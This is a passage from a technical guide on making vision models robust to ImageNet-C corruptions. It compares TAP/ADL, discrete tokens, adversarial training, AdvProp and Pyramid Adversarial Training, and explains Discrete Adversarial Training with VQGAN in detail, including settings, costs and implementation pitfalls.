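TAP alone lowers FAN's mCE to 44.9, ADL alone lowers it to 44.4, and using both lowers it to 43.7. The combination also works in quite different transformers, lowering mCE from 48.5 to 46.6 for DeiT-B and from 54.4 to 51.9 for Swin-B.

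Discrete Adversarial Training helps little with the corruptions that ViTs handle worst. On FAN, the three noise corruptions and pixelation account for more than half of the total improvement. The corruption error falls from 40.1 to 33.9 for Gaussian noise, but only from 51.6 to 51.3 for defocus blur and from 55.0 to 54.4 for zoom blur. It rises slightly for elastic transformation.

ADL is also sensitive to its settings. The improvement on FAN shrinks from 1.7 points to 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3 with thresholds of $1/N$, $3/N$ and $5/N$, respectively. Guo and colleagues compared these settings on ImageNet-C instead of the four extra corruptions meant for tuning, so the best result may slightly overstate the improvement. ADL also improves DeiT and Swin, so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

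### Adding discrete tokens

Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, change only the input of the ViT. (Chengzhi Mao led this work, and Xiaofeng Mao led both the RVT and DAT papers.) A separate encoder turns each patch into a vector and replaces it with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, a fixed list of 1,024 vectors. If $z_e(x)$ is the encoder's output for patch $x$ and $v_k$ is entry $k$ of the codebook, the chosen entry is:

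$$z=\arg\min_k\|z_e(x)-v_k\|$$

The network joins this entry to the usual pixel token and processes the result with ordinary ViT layers. The DAT paper calls the model DrViT.

The codebook can completely remove the effect of small changes to a patch's vector. Suppose the vector is at a distance of 1 from its nearest entry and at least 5 from all the others. A corruption that moves the vector by less than 2 can't change which entry is nearest, so the discrete token stays the same. A larger change may switch the patch to a different entry, and the network then receives the wrong code.

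| Input to ViT-B/16 | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pixel tokens only | 78.73 | 53.51 |
| Discrete tokens only | 78.67 | 55.21 |
| Both | 79.48 | 46.22 |

Discrete tokens alone made the ViT slightly worse on ImageNet-C, although they raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 38.2% to 48.8%. This is plausibly because they preserve an object's shape but lose details that help with corrupted photographs. The pixel tokens supply those details.

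Unlike TAP and ADL, discrete tokens help most with some types of blur. They reduce the CE from 73.4 to 57.4 for glass blur, from 63.2 to 54.6 for defocus blur and from 70.8 to 63.2 for zoom blur, but by less than 2 points for motion blur, contrast and fog.

The encoder is another network, so the improvement might come from its extra capacity. Mao, Jiang and colleagues tested this by giving the ViT continuous features from a convolutional network instead of codes, and found no improvement over the baseline. When they removed the ViT's position information, the mCE rose from 53.5 to 70.0 for the ordinary ViT and from 46.2 to 89.8 for the version with discrete tokens. The codes therefore seem to make the network rely much more on how the parts of an image fit together.

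The main drawback is that the encoder has to run on every test image as well as during training. The result also varies between implementations. When Herrmann and colleagues trained the discrete ViT themselves, its mCE was 49.4, about 3 points worse than the original score.

### Ordinary adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training trains a network on the worst small change to each image. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\mathcal{L}$ for its loss and $\delta$ for the change to the image, the objective is:

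$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p<\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y,\theta)\right]$$

The inner maximum finds the change to the image that raises the loss most within a budget of $\epsilon$. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so the usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), approximates it in a few steps. Each step calculates how the loss varies with each pixel, moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, and reduces the change if it exceeds the budget.

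An $L_2$ budget limits the overall size of the change, and an $L_\infty$ budget limits the change to each pixel value. A 224 by 224 image has 150,528 values. If these range from 0 to 1, an $L_2$ budget of 5.0 spread evenly over them changes each by about 3 of the 255 brightness levels, and an $L_2$ budget of 0.01 changes each by less than a hundredth of one level.

Mao and colleagues tested published ResNet-50s with 14 different budgets, of which the table shows six.

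| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | 76.13 | 76.70 |
| $L_2$, budget 0.01 | 75.68 | 75.33 |
| $L_2$, budget 0.5 | 73.16 | 75.91 |
| $L_2$, budget 1.0 | 70.43 | 78.36 |
| $L_2$, budget 5.0 | 56.13 | 88.98 |
| $L_\infty$, budget 0.5/255 | 73.73 | 76.86 |
| $L_\infty$, budget 8/255 | 54.53 | 91.59 |

The best result improves the mCE by only 1.4 points and takes four times as much training. It uses a perturbation budget so small that the pixel changes are far below one brightness level. Larger budgets make the network worse on both clean and corrupted images.

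AlexNet correctly labels 56.5% of clean images, about the same as the ResNet-50 with an $L_2$ budget of 5.0, but AlexNet's mCE is 100 and the ResNet-50's is 89. The ResNet-50 therefore handles corruption better than another network with similar clean accuracy, which may be due to the adversarial training or to its architecture. Its mCE is still 12 points worse than after standard training because it has lost so much general ability to recognise objects.

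In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) suggest that adversarial and clean images come from different distributions, so a network trained only on adversarial images does worse on clean ones. They trained EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized convolutional network, entirely on adversarial images, and it reached 78.2% accuracy on clean images, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training. When they finished the training with clean images, accuracy was 3.3 percentage points higher. With the same mixed training, the larger EfficientNet-B7 was 0.3 points more accurate than with ordinary training. A network can evidently learn something useful from adversarial images if it also trains on clean ones.

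### AdvProp and separate statistics

AdvProp, the method that Xie and colleagues developed from this result, trains on both kinds of image at once by adding their losses:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{L}(x,y,\theta)+\max_{\delta}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y,\theta)\right]$$

Earlier attempts to train on both clean and adversarial images had reduced clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues blame batch normalization, which rescales each feature using its mean and standard deviation over a batch of images. When a batch mixes the two kinds of image, these statistics fit neither. For example, a feature might have a mean of 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. In an equal mixture, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so after rescaling, the feature's mean on clean images is −0.71 instead of 0.

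AdvProp uses separate batch normalization layers for clean and adversarial images but shares all other weights between them. At test time, it discards the layers for adversarial images, so the network is no larger or slower than one trained without AdvProp.

AdvProp lowered EfficientNet-B7's mCE by 6.5 points to 52.9 and raised its clean accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%. It lowered the mCE of the much smaller EfficientNet-B0 from 70.7 to 66.2. Clean accuracy improved by at most 0.4 points in networks smaller than B4 and by at least 0.6 points in larger ones.

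The attack increases the compute needed for training. Mao and colleagues measured seven times the normal amount for AdvProp with five attack steps and three times with a single step. Shortening the training is a poor way to reduce this, since *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that cutting standard AdvProp to 15 epochs severely reduced its accuracy, to 66.8%. Its own method instead aims to produce the adversarial images with less compute. In tests by Mao and colleagues on ResNet-50, that method kept only part of the robustness gain, with an mCE of 73.3 compared with 70.5 for full AdvProp.

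Another problem with AdvProp is that ViTs have no batch statistics to separate, because their layer normalization rescales each token using only its own values. On the AugReg ViT-B/16, AdvProp lowered the mCE from 54.5 to 51.5, but clean accuracy fell from 79.9% to 79.5%. Mixed batch statistics can't have caused that small loss, so unless it's due to chance, adversarial images must also harm clean accuracy in some other way.

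### Pyramid Adversarial Training

Herrmann and colleagues changed the attack instead. They argue that an attack free to change every pixel separately can destroy the object if the changes are large. Brightening a photograph also changes its pixels a great deal, but the object remains recognisable because the change has a simple structure. Pyramid Adversarial Training therefore allows large changes only if they are the same across a whole block of pixels:

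$$x^a=C\left(x+\sum_{s\in S}m_s\,C_{\epsilon}(\delta_s)\right)$$

Here $\delta_s$ is a pattern of $s \times s$ pixel blocks, $C_\epsilon$ limits its strength, and $m_s$ multiplies the result. The outer $C$ keeps the final image within the normal range of pixel values. The defaults are three block sizes and a limit of 6 brightness levels before multiplication.

| Block size (pixels) | Blocks per colour channel | Multiplier | Largest change (of 255 levels) |
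|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32 × 32 | 49 | 20 | 120 |
| 16 × 16 | 196 | 10 | 60 |
| 1 × 1 | 50,176 | 1 | 6 |

The attack can make a large part of the image much darker or redder, but can change fine detail only slightly. It targets a randomly chosen wrong label, because attacking the correct label directly let the ViT learn to recognise the attack's traces, which revealed the correct label.

Training again uses both clean and adversarial images. On the AugReg ViT-B/16, training with the ordinary pixel attack lowered the mCE from 52.5 to 47.7 and raised clean accuracy from 79.9% to 80.4%. Training with the pyramid attack lowered the mCE to 45.0 and raised clean accuracy to 81.7%. Training with random block patterns instead of an attack left the mCE at 52.5, so the improvement depends on choosing changes that are difficult for the network.

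The benefit of the pyramid attack also depends on how the training code handles dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. ViT training usually includes dropout, but adversarial training has traditionally not used it for the adversarial images, so they train the whole network while clean images train only part of it. Herrmann and colleagues switch off the same parts for both, which they call matched dropout. Without dropout on the adversarial images, training with the pyramid attack gave an mCE of 54.7, worse than training without adversarial images. This setting is worth checking before adding the attack to existing code.

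The pyramid attack has a smaller benefit in a ResNet-50. With separate batch normalization, as in AdvProp, it lowered the mCE from 74.9 to 66.8, but the ordinary pixel attack lowered it to 66.9. Mao and colleagues measured an mCE of 76.4 using the pyramid attack without separate batch normalization, and concluded that the method doesn't suit ResNet-50. The lack of separate batch normalization more likely explains the poor result.

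Very small ViTs can have difficulty learning from strong augmentation and an attack at the same time. With the stronger of two augmentation settings, the pixel attack reduced ViT-Ti/16's clean accuracy from 64.3% to 62.8%, while the pyramid attack raised it to 65.6%. With weaker augmentation, both attacks raised clean accuracy.

Each attack step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) reduces this computation by learning one set of block patterns for the whole dataset, using gradients that training computes anyway. In one comparison, training took 26.6 hours, compared with 36.5 for a one-step pyramid attack, and accuracy on clean images was 74.9% rather than 73.5%. Clean accuracy doesn't establish that the faster method is equally robust to corruption.

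DAT takes another approach to the same problem, using a codebook like the one in DrViT, but only during training.

### Choosing by compute, architecture and data

For a ResNet-50, AugMix combined with DeepAugment is the strongest of these methods, and it doesn't require computing adversarial attacks. For an ordinary ViT-B/16 trained from scratch, Pyramid Adversarial Training gives the best combination of mCE and clean accuracy if there is enough compute. If compute is limited, TAP and ADL add very little computation to transformer training. Discrete tokens suit a ViT better if its main weakness is blur and the application can run the encoder on every image.

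The choice of method can depend on which training data is allowed. With input images of 384 by 384 pixels, discrete tokens lowered ViT-B/16's mCE from 49.6 to 38.7 with ImageNet-21k pretraining and from 59.0 to 46.3 with ImageNet alone, so the extra data led to a better final score but not a bigger improvement. Pyramid Adversarial Training lowered the mCE from 46.7 to 40.9 in a similar test with ImageNet-21k. A comparison that permits only ImageNet would have to exclude the ImageNet-21k results. It should also account for the data used to train any helper network, such as the image-to-image networks in DeepAugment.

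Combining methods doesn't always help. When Herrmann and colleagues applied the pyramid attack to the discrete ViT, its mCE fell from 49.4 to 47.3, but the ordinary ViT with the same attack had a lower mCE of 45.0. All the methods here require training, so someone who can't retrain a model would need a method that adapts it at test time.

The table compares each method with the baseline from the same tests, because the mCE of the same model can vary between papers. The AugReg ViT-B/16 has an mCE of 52.5 in the tests by Herrmann and colleagues, 53.5 in those by Mao, Jiang and colleagues, and 54.5 in the DAT paper, so a 2-point difference between methods from different papers is too small to decide between them. The methods date from 2019 to 2023, so the table is a guide to established baselines, not a ranking of the best methods in 2026.

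| Method | Suitable architecture | Extra compute | Data beyond ImageNet | mCE before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix and DeepAugment | ResNet-50; others need testing | About three times the training, plus making the DeepAugment images | Whatever trained DeepAugment's helper networks | 76.7 → 53.6 (ResNet-50) |
| RVT | A new transformer, preferably small | Little at a similar model size | None | 71.1 → 58.2 (Tiny); 48.5 → 47.3 (Base) |
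| TAP and ADL | Most transformers | About 1% per image for TAP; none at test time for ADL | None | 46.1 → 43.7 (FAN); 48.5 → 46.6 (DeiT-B) |
| Discrete tokens | ViT | An encoder during training and testing | None | 53.5 → 46.2 (ViT-B/16) |
| Same, with more data | ViT | As above, plus larger-scale pretraining | ImageNet-21k | 49.6 → 38.7 (ViT-B/16) |
| AdvProp | Networks with batch normalization | Three to seven times the training | None | 59.4 → 52.9 (EfficientNet-B7) |
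| Pyramid Adversarial Training | ViT with matched dropout | One more forward and backward pass per attack step | None | 52.5 → 45.0 (ViT-B/16) |

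## Training a model with DAT

DAT attacks each training image, then rebuilds it from a learned codebook before the classifier trains on it.

### Why make images discrete

Adversarial training usually lowers an image classifier's accuracy on clean images, but Mao and colleagues cite two studies in which it improved language models. They suggest this is because text consists of discrete symbols, so an attack on a sentence produces something a person might type, such as a word with a typo. An attack on an image can shift every pixel by a tiny amount, which produces a pattern that no camera would record. Training on such patterns mainly prepares a classifier for more attacks, whereas a language model trained on typos will also meet them in real text.

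This idea motivated DAT, but it isn't an established explanation. FreeLB, the method in one of the two language studies, alters the continuous vectors that represent words rather than the words themselves, so discrete input can't be the only reason adversarial training helps language models. The case for DAT therefore depends on its results with images.

### How VQGAN rebuilds an image

DAT takes its visual equivalent of a vocabulary from VQGAN, an image autoencoder that *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2020) introduced for generating images. VQGAN's encoder, a convolutional network, turns an image $x$ into a grid of vectors, $v=\mathrm{Enc}(x)$. As in DrViT, a lookup then replaces each vector with the nearest codebook entry, giving a new grid, $v_q$.

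Finally, a decoder turns the chosen entries back into an image:

$$\hat{x}=\mathrm{Dec}(v_q)$$

Mao and colleagues write $\mathcal{Q}(x)$ for the whole process. The VQGAN in their main experiments uses one vector for each block of 8 by 8 pixels, and its codebook has 16,384 entries of four numbers each. An image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 28 by 28, or 784 codes. At 14 bits per code, these take up 1,372 bytes, compared with 150,528 for the original pixel values. The decoder reconstructs the missing detail from what it learned about images in training.

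VQGAN learns by comparing rebuilt images with the originals. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell them apart, which pushes the decoder to produce realistic detail. Two more terms keep the encoder and the codebook in step:

$$\|\mathrm{sg}[\mathrm{Enc}(x)]-v_q\|_2^2+\|\mathrm{sg}[v_q]-\mathrm{Enc}(x)\|_2^2$$

Here sg means that training treats the value in brackets as a constant. The first term moves codebook entries towards the encoder's vectors, and the second keeps the encoder's vectors close to their matched entries. *Generating Diverse High-Fidelity Images with VQ-VAE-2* (2019) calls these terms the codebook loss and the commitment loss. Most users won't need to train their own VQGAN, because Mao and colleagues used published weights and never updated them.

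The claim that DAT needs no extra data holds only for the classifier's training images, which all come from ImageNet. In the main experiments, the VQGAN that reconstructs those images was trained on OpenImages, a separate collection of photographs.

### One training step

DAT keeps the objective of ordinary adversarial training but rebuilds the changed image, $x+\delta$, before computing the classifier's loss, $\ell_\theta$:

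$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,\ell_\theta\big(\mathcal{Q}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The formula sets no limit on $\delta$. Taken literally, it would allow a change that turned a bus into a dog. In practice, the limit comes from the search, which takes a single small step:

1. Rebuild each image in the batch to get $\hat{x}=\mathcal{Q}(x)$.
2. Run the classifier on $\hat{x}$ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of $\hat{x}$.
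3. Multiply the gradient by the step size $\alpha$, normally 0.1, to get $\delta$, and add $\delta$ to the original image $x$.
4. Rebuild the result to get $x_{\text{adv}}=\mathcal{Q}(x+\delta)$.
5. Update the classifier's weights to lower its loss on $x_{\text{adv}}$, with the original label.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong because DAT computes the gradient on the rebuilt image but adds it to the original. *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2023), which builds on DAT, describes the process more loosely: VQGAN rebuilds the image, the attack adds its change, and VQGAN rebuilds the result. A programmer following that description might add the change to the rebuilt image, which would then lose detail to VQGAN twice.

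Attacks on language models often try out replacement words directly. This would be hard with visual codes because they have no synonyms to choose from, and there are almost 13 million ways to change just one of the 784 codes. DAT instead uses the gradient to find a direction for the change without trying any replacements.

DAT's images look much more natural than ordinary adversarial images. Mao and colleagues measured this with FID, a statistical distance between a set of images and real ones, and got 14.65 for DAT's images and 65.18 for images from a pixel attack. In one of their examples, DAT changed the colour of a cat's eyes. In another, it made an otter look more like a dog, so the classifier would have trained on a wrong label. They believe such cases are rare but don't count them.

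DAT also works without AdvProp's separate batch normalization layers. Mao and colleagues compared feature statistics in the last batch normalization layer of a ResNet-50 over 1,000 batches of images. The correlation between the statistics for DAT's images and those for clean images was most often around 0.95, higher than for pixel attacks. One set of statistics can therefore fit both DAT's images and clean images fairly well.

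### Getting a gradient past the codebook

Step 2 relies on two approximations. The attack needs to know how the loss, $\ell$, depends on the original pixels. By the chain rule, that gradient has one factor each for the encoder, the lookup, the decoder and the classifier:

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial v_q}{\partial v}\cdot\frac{\partial\hat{x}}{\partial v_q}\cdot\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\hat{x}}$$

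The lookup's factor, $\partial v_q/\partial v$, makes the whole gradient zero almost everywhere. A tiny change to an encoder vector almost never changes which entry is nearest, so this derivative is zero except at the boundary between two entries, where it doesn't exist. Yet a slightly larger change might select a different code and visibly alter the image.

The usual remedy is a straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient from $v_q$ to $v$ as if the lookup had left the vector unchanged. VQGAN itself is trained this way. This method still requires backpropagating through the decoder and the encoder, which are both large. Mao and colleagues estimate that this takes more than three times the memory and computation of ordinary adversarial training, which only requires backpropagating through the classifier.

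Their second approximation extends the trick to the whole of VQGAN. A good VQGAN returns almost the same image it received, so they assume that any change to $x$ produces an equal change in $\hat{x}$:

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial\hat{x}}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\hat{x}}\approx\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\hat{x}}$$

The remaining factor is the gradient with respect to the rebuilt image, which requires a backward pass through the classifier only. VQGAN needs only two forward passes.

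The assumption is stronger than it looks, because two images can be almost identical and still respond quite differently to a small change, as the zero derivative of the lookup shows. Mao and colleagues displayed gradients computed without backpropagating through VQGAN beside gradients computed with it, and judged the match accurate. But both sets skip the lookup's true derivative, so the comparison tests only the second approximation, and they did not measure the match numerically. Better evidence is that swapping the same share of codes at random helps less than following the gradient.

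### A toy example with two codes

Suppose an image has a single pixel and the codebook has two entries, 0.2 and 0.8. The encoder and decoder pass values through unchanged, so VQGAN simply rounds the pixel to the nearer entry, with the boundary at 0.5. The classifier gives the correct label a probability of

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-2\hat{x})}}$$

and the loss is $-\ln p$. A brighter pixel makes the classifier less sure of the correct label. The table follows two such images through a training step.

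| Step | First image | Second image |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original pixel, $x$ | 0.470 | 0.400 |
| Rebuilt pixel, $\hat{x}$ | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Loss on $\hat{x}$ | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| Gradient on $\hat{x}$ | 0.709 | 0.709 |
| $x$ plus 0.1 times the gradient | 0.541 | 0.471 |
| Rebuilt again, $x_{\text{adv}}$ | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| Loss on $x_{\text{adv}}$ | 1.037 | 0.437 |

In the first image, a change of 0.07 crosses the boundary, and the classifier's input jumps by 0.6. The probability of the correct label drops from 0.646 to 0.354, and the classifier trains on this harder image. The second image receives the same change but does not cross the boundary, so the classifier trains on an ordinary rebuilt image.

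The true gradient is zero in both cases, because moving either pixel by 0.01 would not change its code. The approximation still gives a direction to step in, but the step changes the code only if the pixel is close enough to the boundary.

A real image contains both cases. At the default step size with a ResNet-50, DAT changes 3.8% of the codes, or about 30 of the 784. Each new code mainly alters its own part of the image, although VQGAN also has an attention layer that lets distant regions influence each other.

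### Choosing the settings

Mao and colleagues varied the settings mostly on ResNet-50, which without DAT has 76.13% accuracy on clean images and an mCE of 76.70. They report one result per setting, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

#### Step size

| Step size | Codes changed (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under FGSM (%) | mCE |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 76.38 | 23.94 | 76.31 |
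| 0.1 | 3.8 | 76.52 | 30.66 | 74.16 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 75.93 | 34.47 | 75.09 |
| 0.4 | 13 | 74.28 | 36.20 | 77.25 |

With a step size of 0, the ResNet-50 trains on rebuilt images without any attack, and its mCE hardly improves. Its mCE is best at a step size of 0.1, and at 0.4 it is worse than without DAT. Accuracy under FGSM, a one-step adversarial attack, keeps rising as the step size increases, so choosing the step size by resistance to attack would give the wrong value for ImageNet-C.

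A ViT is less sensitive to step size. Mao and colleagues found no large drop in its clean accuracy or its accuracy under distribution shift even at a step size of 0.4, so there may be room to try larger steps. They compared step sizes on the 15 test corruptions, but a new search should use the four extra corruptions meant for tuning.

#### Codebook and image quality

The next table compares networks for reconstructing the images. The last row uses the autoencoder from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. FID here measures the quality of plain reconstruction, and lower is better.

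| Network and training data | Pixels per code | Codebook entries | FID | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VQGAN, OpenImages (default) | 8 × 8 | 16,384 | 1.14 | 76.52 | 74.16 |
| VQGAN, OpenImages | 8 × 8 | 256 | 1.49 | 76.52 | 74.06 |
| VQGAN, OpenImages | 16 × 16 | 16,384 | 5.15 | 75.65 | 74.71 |
| VQGAN, ImageNet | 16 × 16 | 16,384 | 4.98 | 75.88 | 75.38 |
| DALL-E, private data | 8 × 8 | 8,192 | 32.01 | 75.23 | 74.26 |

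Cutting the codebook from 16,384 entries to 256 made no real difference to clean accuracy or mCE. The larger codebook did slightly better on other kinds of distribution shift, such as ImageNet-R (41.9% against 41.0%), so there is little reason to use the smaller one.

The quality of the rebuilt images affects clean accuracy. DALL-E's autoencoder blurs images noticeably, and the classifier trained with it was 1.3 points less accurate on clean images than the one trained with the default VQGAN, but its mCE was only 0.1 worse. *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* likewise notes that using a stronger network to rebuild the images brings minimal improvement, and uses a standard pretrained VQGAN.

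Someone who is allowed to use only ImageNet has to use the VQGAN in the fourth row. DAT then lowers ResNet-50's mCE by 1.3 points instead of 2.5. The larger blocks are probably part of the reason for the smaller improvement, since the OpenImages VQGAN with the same block size also did worse than the default.

#### Pixel limits and test-time rebuilding

Ordinary adversarial training often caps the change to each pixel. In DAT, a cap of one brightness level gave an mCE of 75.53, two levels gave 74.87 and four gave 74.12, compared with 74.16 with no cap. Clean accuracy was highest with no cap. Since a tight cap worsens mCE and a loose one changes almost nothing, the simplest choice is to leave it out.

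The network trains on rebuilt images, so it might seem sensible to rebuild the test images too. This made results worse on nearly every test except adversarial attacks:

| Model with DAT | Rebuild test images? | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under FGSM (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | No | 76.52 | 30.66 | 74.16 |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 74.80 | 55.40 | 76.06 |
| ViT-B/16 with AugReg | No | 81.46 | 51.82 | 44.65 |
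| ViT-B/16 with AugReg | Yes | 80.12 | 61.65 | 48.43 |

A plausible reason is that rebuilding discards details that the classifier can still use, especially when corruption has already removed some. Accuracy under FGSM may be higher only because the attack was weaker, since FGSM depends on gradients and a codebook lookup in the classifier's path makes them hard to compute. For ImageNet-C, VQGAN should be removed after training.

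### What DAT costs

Mao and colleagues trained on 32 RTX 2080 Ti GPUs and reported that DAT takes 3.5 times as long as normal training, so a two-day run would take a week. In the same comparison, adversarial training with ten attack steps takes 11 times as long as normal training. DAT is faster because it takes one step instead of ten, since AdvProp with a single step takes three times as long as normal training, slightly less than DAT.

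The figure of 3.5 won't hold for every classifier. VQGAN uses the same compute per image whatever network is being trained, so it should increase total compute proportionally more for a small network than for a ViT-Huge. The rebuilt images from step 1 could rarely be saved and reused to avoid one pass through VQGAN, because standard recipes crop and alter each image differently every time.

Resolution has a bigger effect because the memory and computation that VQGAN needs grow with the square of the image's side length. Going from 224 to 384 pixels multiplies both by about three, and going from 224 to 1,024 pixels multiplies them by about 21.

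Using DAT for only part of the training saves compute. For their largest model, a ViT-Huge with ordinary MAE pretraining, Mao and colleagues applied DAT only while fine-tuning on labelled images. When they used DAT during self-supervised pretraining of other models, they pretrained for only 100 or 200 epochs to limit the compute.

*Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* attacks a large pretrained teacher instead of the model being trained, and trains the smaller network on the images that most mislead the teacher. The paper describes the extra computation as minor compared with DAT's. But the method needs a suitable teacher, and any comparison has to account for the teacher's training data.

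### What the pseudocode leaves open

The published pseudocode is unclear about two details that could change the result. Before starting a long run, readers can look them up in the training script in EasyRobust, the library in which Mao and colleagues released their code.

The first detail is the scale of the gradient. The formula multiplies the raw gradient by 0.1, but the gradient's size depends on how the code is written. Averaging the loss over a batch of 256 images makes each image's gradient 256 times smaller than summing the loss would. Rescaling the pixel values also changes the gradient's size, as does mixed-precision training, which temporarily multiplies the loss by a large number. A step size of 0.1 could therefore be far too small in one program and far too large in another.

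In the experiments with pixel caps, a cap of one brightness level made the results worse, so DAT's changes must often be larger than that. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a change spread evenly over the image, the gradient for one image would need a length of about 15 to reach one level, or about 3,900 before averaging over a batch of 256. This suggests the code doesn't use a batch-averaged gradient without rescaling it. The code probably doesn't follow FGSM in using only the gradient's sign either, because that would change every pixel value by about 25 levels. A cap of four levels would then have cut the change by more than 80%, but that cap made almost no difference to the results.

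The second detail is whether training also uses clean images. The last line of the pseudocode lowers the loss on $x_{\text{adv}}$ alone, and Mao and colleagues say that with a step size of 0 the network trains only on rebuilt images. Both suggest that DAT trains without clean images, although AdvProp and Pyramid Adversarial Training include them. When Mao and colleagues combined DAT with AugMix, they applied AugMix's consistency penalty only to clean samples, so that version does use clean images.

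The reported training compute doesn't show whether DAT also trains on clean images. For the other methods, it matches one unit per attack step plus one for each version of the image that the network trains on: 11 for ten-step adversarial training, 7 for AdvProp with five steps and 3 for AdvProp with one. By that count, DAT would need two units without clean images and three with them. Its reported total is 3.5, which leaves 1.5 or 0.5 units for the two passes through VQGAN, and both are possible.

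The share of codes that change can be used to set the step size without knowing how the original implementation scales the gradient. It takes one or two extra lines to encode $x$ and $x+\delta$ and count the positions where the codes differ. For a ResNet-50, the step size should bring the share close to 3.8%.

### Signs of a faulty run

A single batch is enough to reveal the first five faults in the table. The other three appear only when training ends.

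| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt images look tinted, washed out or badly blurred before any attack | VQGAN and the classifier expect pixel values on different scales, or the VQGAN weights are wrong |
| Almost no codes change | The gradient is too small, often because the code averages the loss over the batch |
| 13% of codes or more change | The step is too large |
| Codes change, but the average loss on $x_{\text{adv}}$ is no higher than on $\hat{x}$ | The step has the wrong sign, or the gradient belongs to a different batch |
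| Memory use is several times that of ordinary adversarial training | The program is computing gradients backwards through VQGAN |
| ResNet-50's mCE stays near 76.3 | The attack has no effect, as with a step size of 0 |
| ResNet-50's clean accuracy falls to about 74.3% | The step is too large, as with a step size of 0.4 |
| The ViT's clean accuracy is about 80.1% and its mCE about 48.4 | VQGAN is still running at test time |

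It also helps to train the same network without DAT in the same code. If this baseline, the AugReg ViT-B/16, doesn't come close to 79.9% clean accuracy and an mCE of 54.5, the fault lies in the basic recipe or the test script. A DAT run is unlikely to match the published scores exactly. Even the DAT ViT-B/16 released with the public code has a clean accuracy of 81.38% and an mCE of 45.59, almost a point worse than the 44.65 in the paper.

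## Judging what DAT gains on ImageNet-C

Mao and colleagues trained four networks with and without DAT. The mCE was lower with DAT for all four, by almost 10 points for one and by less than 3 for each of the others.

| Model | Clean accuracy, without → with DAT (%) | mCE, without → with DAT | Change in mCE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 76.13 → 76.52 | 76.70 → 74.16 | −2.54 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.82 → 77.10 | 53.55 → 50.82 | −2.73 |
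| ViT-B/16 with AugReg | 79.91 → 81.46 | 54.50 → 44.65 | −9.85 |
| ViT-Huge with MAE pretraining | 86.90 → 87.02 | 33.92 → 31.40 | −2.52 |

Clean accuracy also rose in every case, which ordinary adversarial training rarely achieves. DAT takes much longer than normal training, but Herrmann and colleagues report that extra training time does not improve an ordinary ViT-B/16, so a baseline trained for longer would probably not change the comparison.

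Only the ViT-B/16 gained a lot from DAT. The ViT-Huge's mCE fell by no more points than the ResNets', but it had fewer errors to remove and used DAT only during fine-tuning. In relative terms, DAT lowered mCE by 18% for the ViT-B/16, 7% for the ViT-Huge, and 3% and 5% for the two ResNets. ViTs may therefore benefit more than ResNets, but two ViTs are too few to predict how much another would gain.

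### How much of the record is due to DAT

The ViT-Huge's 31.40 was a record in 2022, but newer models have beaten it. That score is 46.2 points better than the plain ViT-B/16's 77.61. The AugReg recipe accounts for 23.1 of those points, switching to a ViT-Huge with MAE pretraining for 20.6, and DAT for only 2.5.

These shares depend on the order of the steps. If DAT is added to the AugReg ViT-B/16 first, it accounts for 9.85 points of the improvement. Size and pretraining still account for more, at 13.25 points.

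*MultiMAE* (2022) helps to separate the effects of size and pretraining because it includes results for several ViT-Base models. A ViT-B with MAE pretraining had an mCE of 51.6, slightly worse than the 49.7 of a ViT-B with ordinary supervised training, despite higher clean accuracy (83.3% against 81.8%). MAE pretraining alone therefore doesn't seem to make a ViT robust to corruption. The ViT-Huge's mCE is almost 18 points lower than the MAE ViT-B's, which suggests that size matters a great deal.

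But size may help much less without suitable pretraining. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), a ViT-Huge with MAE pretraining correctly labelled 68.2% of ImageNet-A, compared with 33.1% for a supervised ViT-Huge. ImageNet-A doesn't test corruption, so the comparison is only indirect evidence.

The *MultiMAE* results also make DAT's 44.65 look less exceptional. Two other pretraining methods, DINO and MoCo-v3, produced ViT-Bs with mCEs of 45.5 and 46.2 and clean accuracies of about 83%. Both methods train a network to produce similar features for different versions of the same image. The training setups differ too much to rank these models against DAT, but a ViT-B can evidently reach a similar score without adversarial images.

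### Gains and losses by corruption

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | ResNet-50, without → with DAT | Change | ViT-B/16, without → with DAT | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
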